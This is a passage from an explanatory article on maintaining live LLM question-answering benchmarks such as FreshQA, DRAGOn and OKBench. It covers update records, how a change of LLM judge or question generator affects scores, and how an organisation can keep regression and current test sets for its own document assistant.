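FreshLLMs tested models without search in April 2023. Depending on the model, between 0.8% and 46.4% of the main answers were correct. When every claim in the response also had to be correct and current, the best score was 32.0%. GPT-4 never scored above 15% on questions about fast-changing or recent facts, and it refused to answer 60% of the fast-changing ones. Adding Google results to its prompt raised its overall score by 32.6 points on the looser standard and 49.0 points on the stricter one.

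These results took more than 50,000 human judgements. To make later tests cheaper, Vu and colleagues built an LLM judge, which agreed with people on about 96% of answers.

The updates continued for at least two years, though not quite every week. A May 2025 copy of the project page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 54 dated versions from 26 February 2024 to 6 May 2025. A strict weekly schedule would have produced 63. The United States changed presidents during the longest gap, from 18 December 2024 to 3 February 2025, so anyone who tested a system in late January had to use answers from before the inauguration.

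The latest publicly recorded version is from 24 November 2025 and appears in Wizwand's *SOTA Factuality-based Question Answering benchmarks and papers with code*. Researchers still use the set. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026), for example, reports results on 500 of its questions.

Revising only the answers leaves some questions with outdated wording. One sample answer in NVIDIA's *FreshQA Evaluator* documentation names Friedrich Merz as German chancellor, an office he took in May 2025, but another sample question asks which country Joe Biden has visited most "during his presidency so far". His term ended that January, so the question needs to be reworded or moved to the false-premise group. The same page lists Rafael Nadal's number of Grand Slam titles as slow-changing, although he retired in 2024.

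### Have the live benchmarks stayed live?

The next table compares what seven projects promised with the latest release that a paper, project page or stored copy shows. Later releases may exist.

| Benchmark | First release | Promised schedule | Latest release found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealTime QA | June 2022 | New questions weekly | 12 January 2024 |
| FreshQA | October 2023 | Revised answers weekly | 24 November 2025 |
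| DailyQA | January 2025 | New questions weekly, answers daily | January 2025 |
| OKBench | February 2025 | Whenever someone runs it | 22 March 2025 |
| DRAGOn | By April 2025 | "Regularly" | 3 July 2025 |
| LiveSearchBench | 2025 | "Continually", with no interval | The 1,000-question version of 2026 |
| LiveBrowseComp | 2026 | No interval found | The original 335 questions |

DRAGOn's latest known release is version 1.34.1. Chernogorskii and colleagues raise the middle number by one for each release, so they had probably made about 34 by July 2025. In April 2026, the leaderboard page, ai-forever's *DRAGON. Dynamic RAG Benchmark On News*, still showed version 1.34.1 beside a statement that the questions are updated regularly. No later copy of the page has been found, so this may have changed.

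FreshQA has the longest record of updates, and people revise it by hand. Automation makes each question cheaper to produce, but someone still has to run, pay for and repair the pipeline. Research groups also get more credit for creating a new benchmark than for updating an existing one. The date of a benchmark's latest release is therefore better evidence that it is current than the word "live" in its name.

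Automation makes it easier for outsiders to take over a benchmark's upkeep. Anyone can run OKBench's pipeline, and DailyQA's script can look up an answer for any date in Wikipedia's page history, even if Cheng and Dou publish nothing more. The script only works while Wikipedia keeps the relevant infobox field.

New material is still plentiful. In August 2026, a question set on Hugging Face included a question about a battery factory that had been in the news five days earlier.

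### When the judge, the generator or a source changes

Replacing the LLM judge can change a system's score even if its answers stay the same. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time and a judge agrees with people on 96% of its answers. If the judge's only errors are accepting wrong answers, the score is 74%. If its only errors are rejecting right answers, the score is 66%. So two judges with the same agreement rate can give scores eight points apart.

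Different models judge responses to FreshQA. The FreshLLMs page recommends one version of GPT-4 over a later one that agreed slightly less with people, while NVIDIA's evaluator uses GPT-4o by default and lets users choose another model. Comparing two FreshQA scores therefore requires knowing the date of the answers and which model was the judge.

Maintainers can measure the effect of a new judge by storing every system's answers and grading them with both the old and new judges. A few hundred answers graded by people would help show which judge is more accurate. The judge's instructions need a version number too. One rule in the instructions printed in *RAG-TESTER* (2026), a system for testing RAG pipelines, misspells the name of a question type. Correcting the spelling could change some verdicts, so it belongs in a new release.

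A new question generator can change the questions themselves, because it may choose different facts or write wrong options that are easier to rule out. To check for this, maintainers can have the old and new generators write questions from the same documents and run the same system on both sets. They have to do this while the old model is still available. *TimeStampEval* (2025), a study of text search, tested several OpenAI models in a pilot, but before the full experiment was ready, OpenAI announced that it would replace them.

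The date of a release can also be ambiguous. OKBench's example set is labelled 22 March 2025, but GPT-4.1, the model that wrote its questions, has a version dated 14 April 2025, so the questions were probably written later from stored articles. This matters little for the answers, but a release should record the dates of its documents and its questions separately.

A benchmark's sources can close, move behind a paywall or change their terms. Kasai and colleagues sometimes found that an article in their search results had already disappeared. A maintainer can collect from several sites so that losing one doesn't end the project, but the loss will still change the mix of topics. According to the position paper on AI competitions, many fields have no source of frequent new material.

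Human review usually costs far more than computing. A full OKBench run costs about $4, but checking 200 of its questions costs $200 if a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends two minutes on each. Checking all 600 FreshQA answers every week would take ten hours at one minute each. If review dates limit the weekly check to the 150 fast-changing answers, it would take two and a half hours.

### Maintaining tests for an organisation's own assistant

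An organisation that tests its own document assistant has some advantages over a public benchmark. It owns most of the documents and can find out when someone edits them. The shop that extended its return period from 30 days to 60 could store a record like this for each test question:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How long do I have to return a coat? |
| Reference answer | 30 days |
| Corpus version | 1 March 2026 |
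| Source | Returns policy, section 2 |
| Supporting passage | "Customers can return clothing within 30 days." |
| Next review | 1 September 2026 |

*RAG-TESTER* similarly records the source document, the location and the relevant text for its questions. Storing the text itself lets software find a passage again after it moves, which FreshStack's position-based labels don't allow.

After each change to the documents, the shop can update its questions as follows:

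1. Software searches the new corpus for each stored passage, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters.
2. If it finds the same passage in the same document, it keeps the question and updates the location if necessary.
3. If the passage has changed or disappeared, it flags the question.
4. A person decides whether the answer still holds, needs revision or no longer exists. The new record gets the new corpus version.

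The shop should finish this review before publishing a score rather than leave out the flagged questions, because those questions best test whether the assistant has noticed a change.

This procedure misses a new document that overrides an old one. The shop might announce a 60-day return period for Christmas in a separate notice and leave the policy unchanged, so the stored passage would still match. To catch such cases, the software can use each test question to search only the newly added documents and show a person the closest matches. The review dates provide a second chance to notice them.

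Questions that the assistant should decline to answer need the same search, because they have no supporting passage to compare and a newly added document may make them answerable. *RAG-TESTER* includes such questions and passes a system that says it lacks the information.

The shop also needs two sets of questions. The first is a stable set for catching regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer do. Its questions and reference answers stay the same, and the assistant always searches the March snapshot, where "30 days" remains correct. Developers run this set whenever they change the retriever, prompt or model. Because the documents and answers are fixed, a lower score comes from a change in the system, a change in the judge, or chance.

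The second set uses the current documents. It includes the revised question with the answer "60 days" and questions that customers have recently asked. Developers should not tune on these before the test. If the stable score holds but the new score falls, they should check the new documents and questions first. For example, the shop may have added a file type that its software can't read properly.

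Suppose the assistant newly fails 12 of 200 stable questions and newly passes 4 after a change to the prompt. The score falls by four percentage points, but chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in thirteen. Language models can also answer the same question differently between runs. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) therefore takes repeated runs into account when auditing how changes to a corpus affect answers. The developers should rerun the 16 questions whose results changed several times with both prompts and read the answers that keep failing.

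When an answer changes, the shop's assistant has to be run again on the current corpus, because it always answers from supplied documents. Its stored answer of "30 days" doesn't show whether it would find the new policy. After *AusClinBench* corrected its reference answer on acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline, it regraded only the stored answers that models had given without seeing the rule. It left the results blank where the prompt had supplied the rule, presumably because that rule was out of date.

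The work is manageable for a small set of questions. If a monthly update changes the passages behind 5% of 200 questions, a person has 10 to review. Reviewing those at 10 minutes each, then writing and checking 20 new questions at 15 minutes each, takes a little under seven hours a month.
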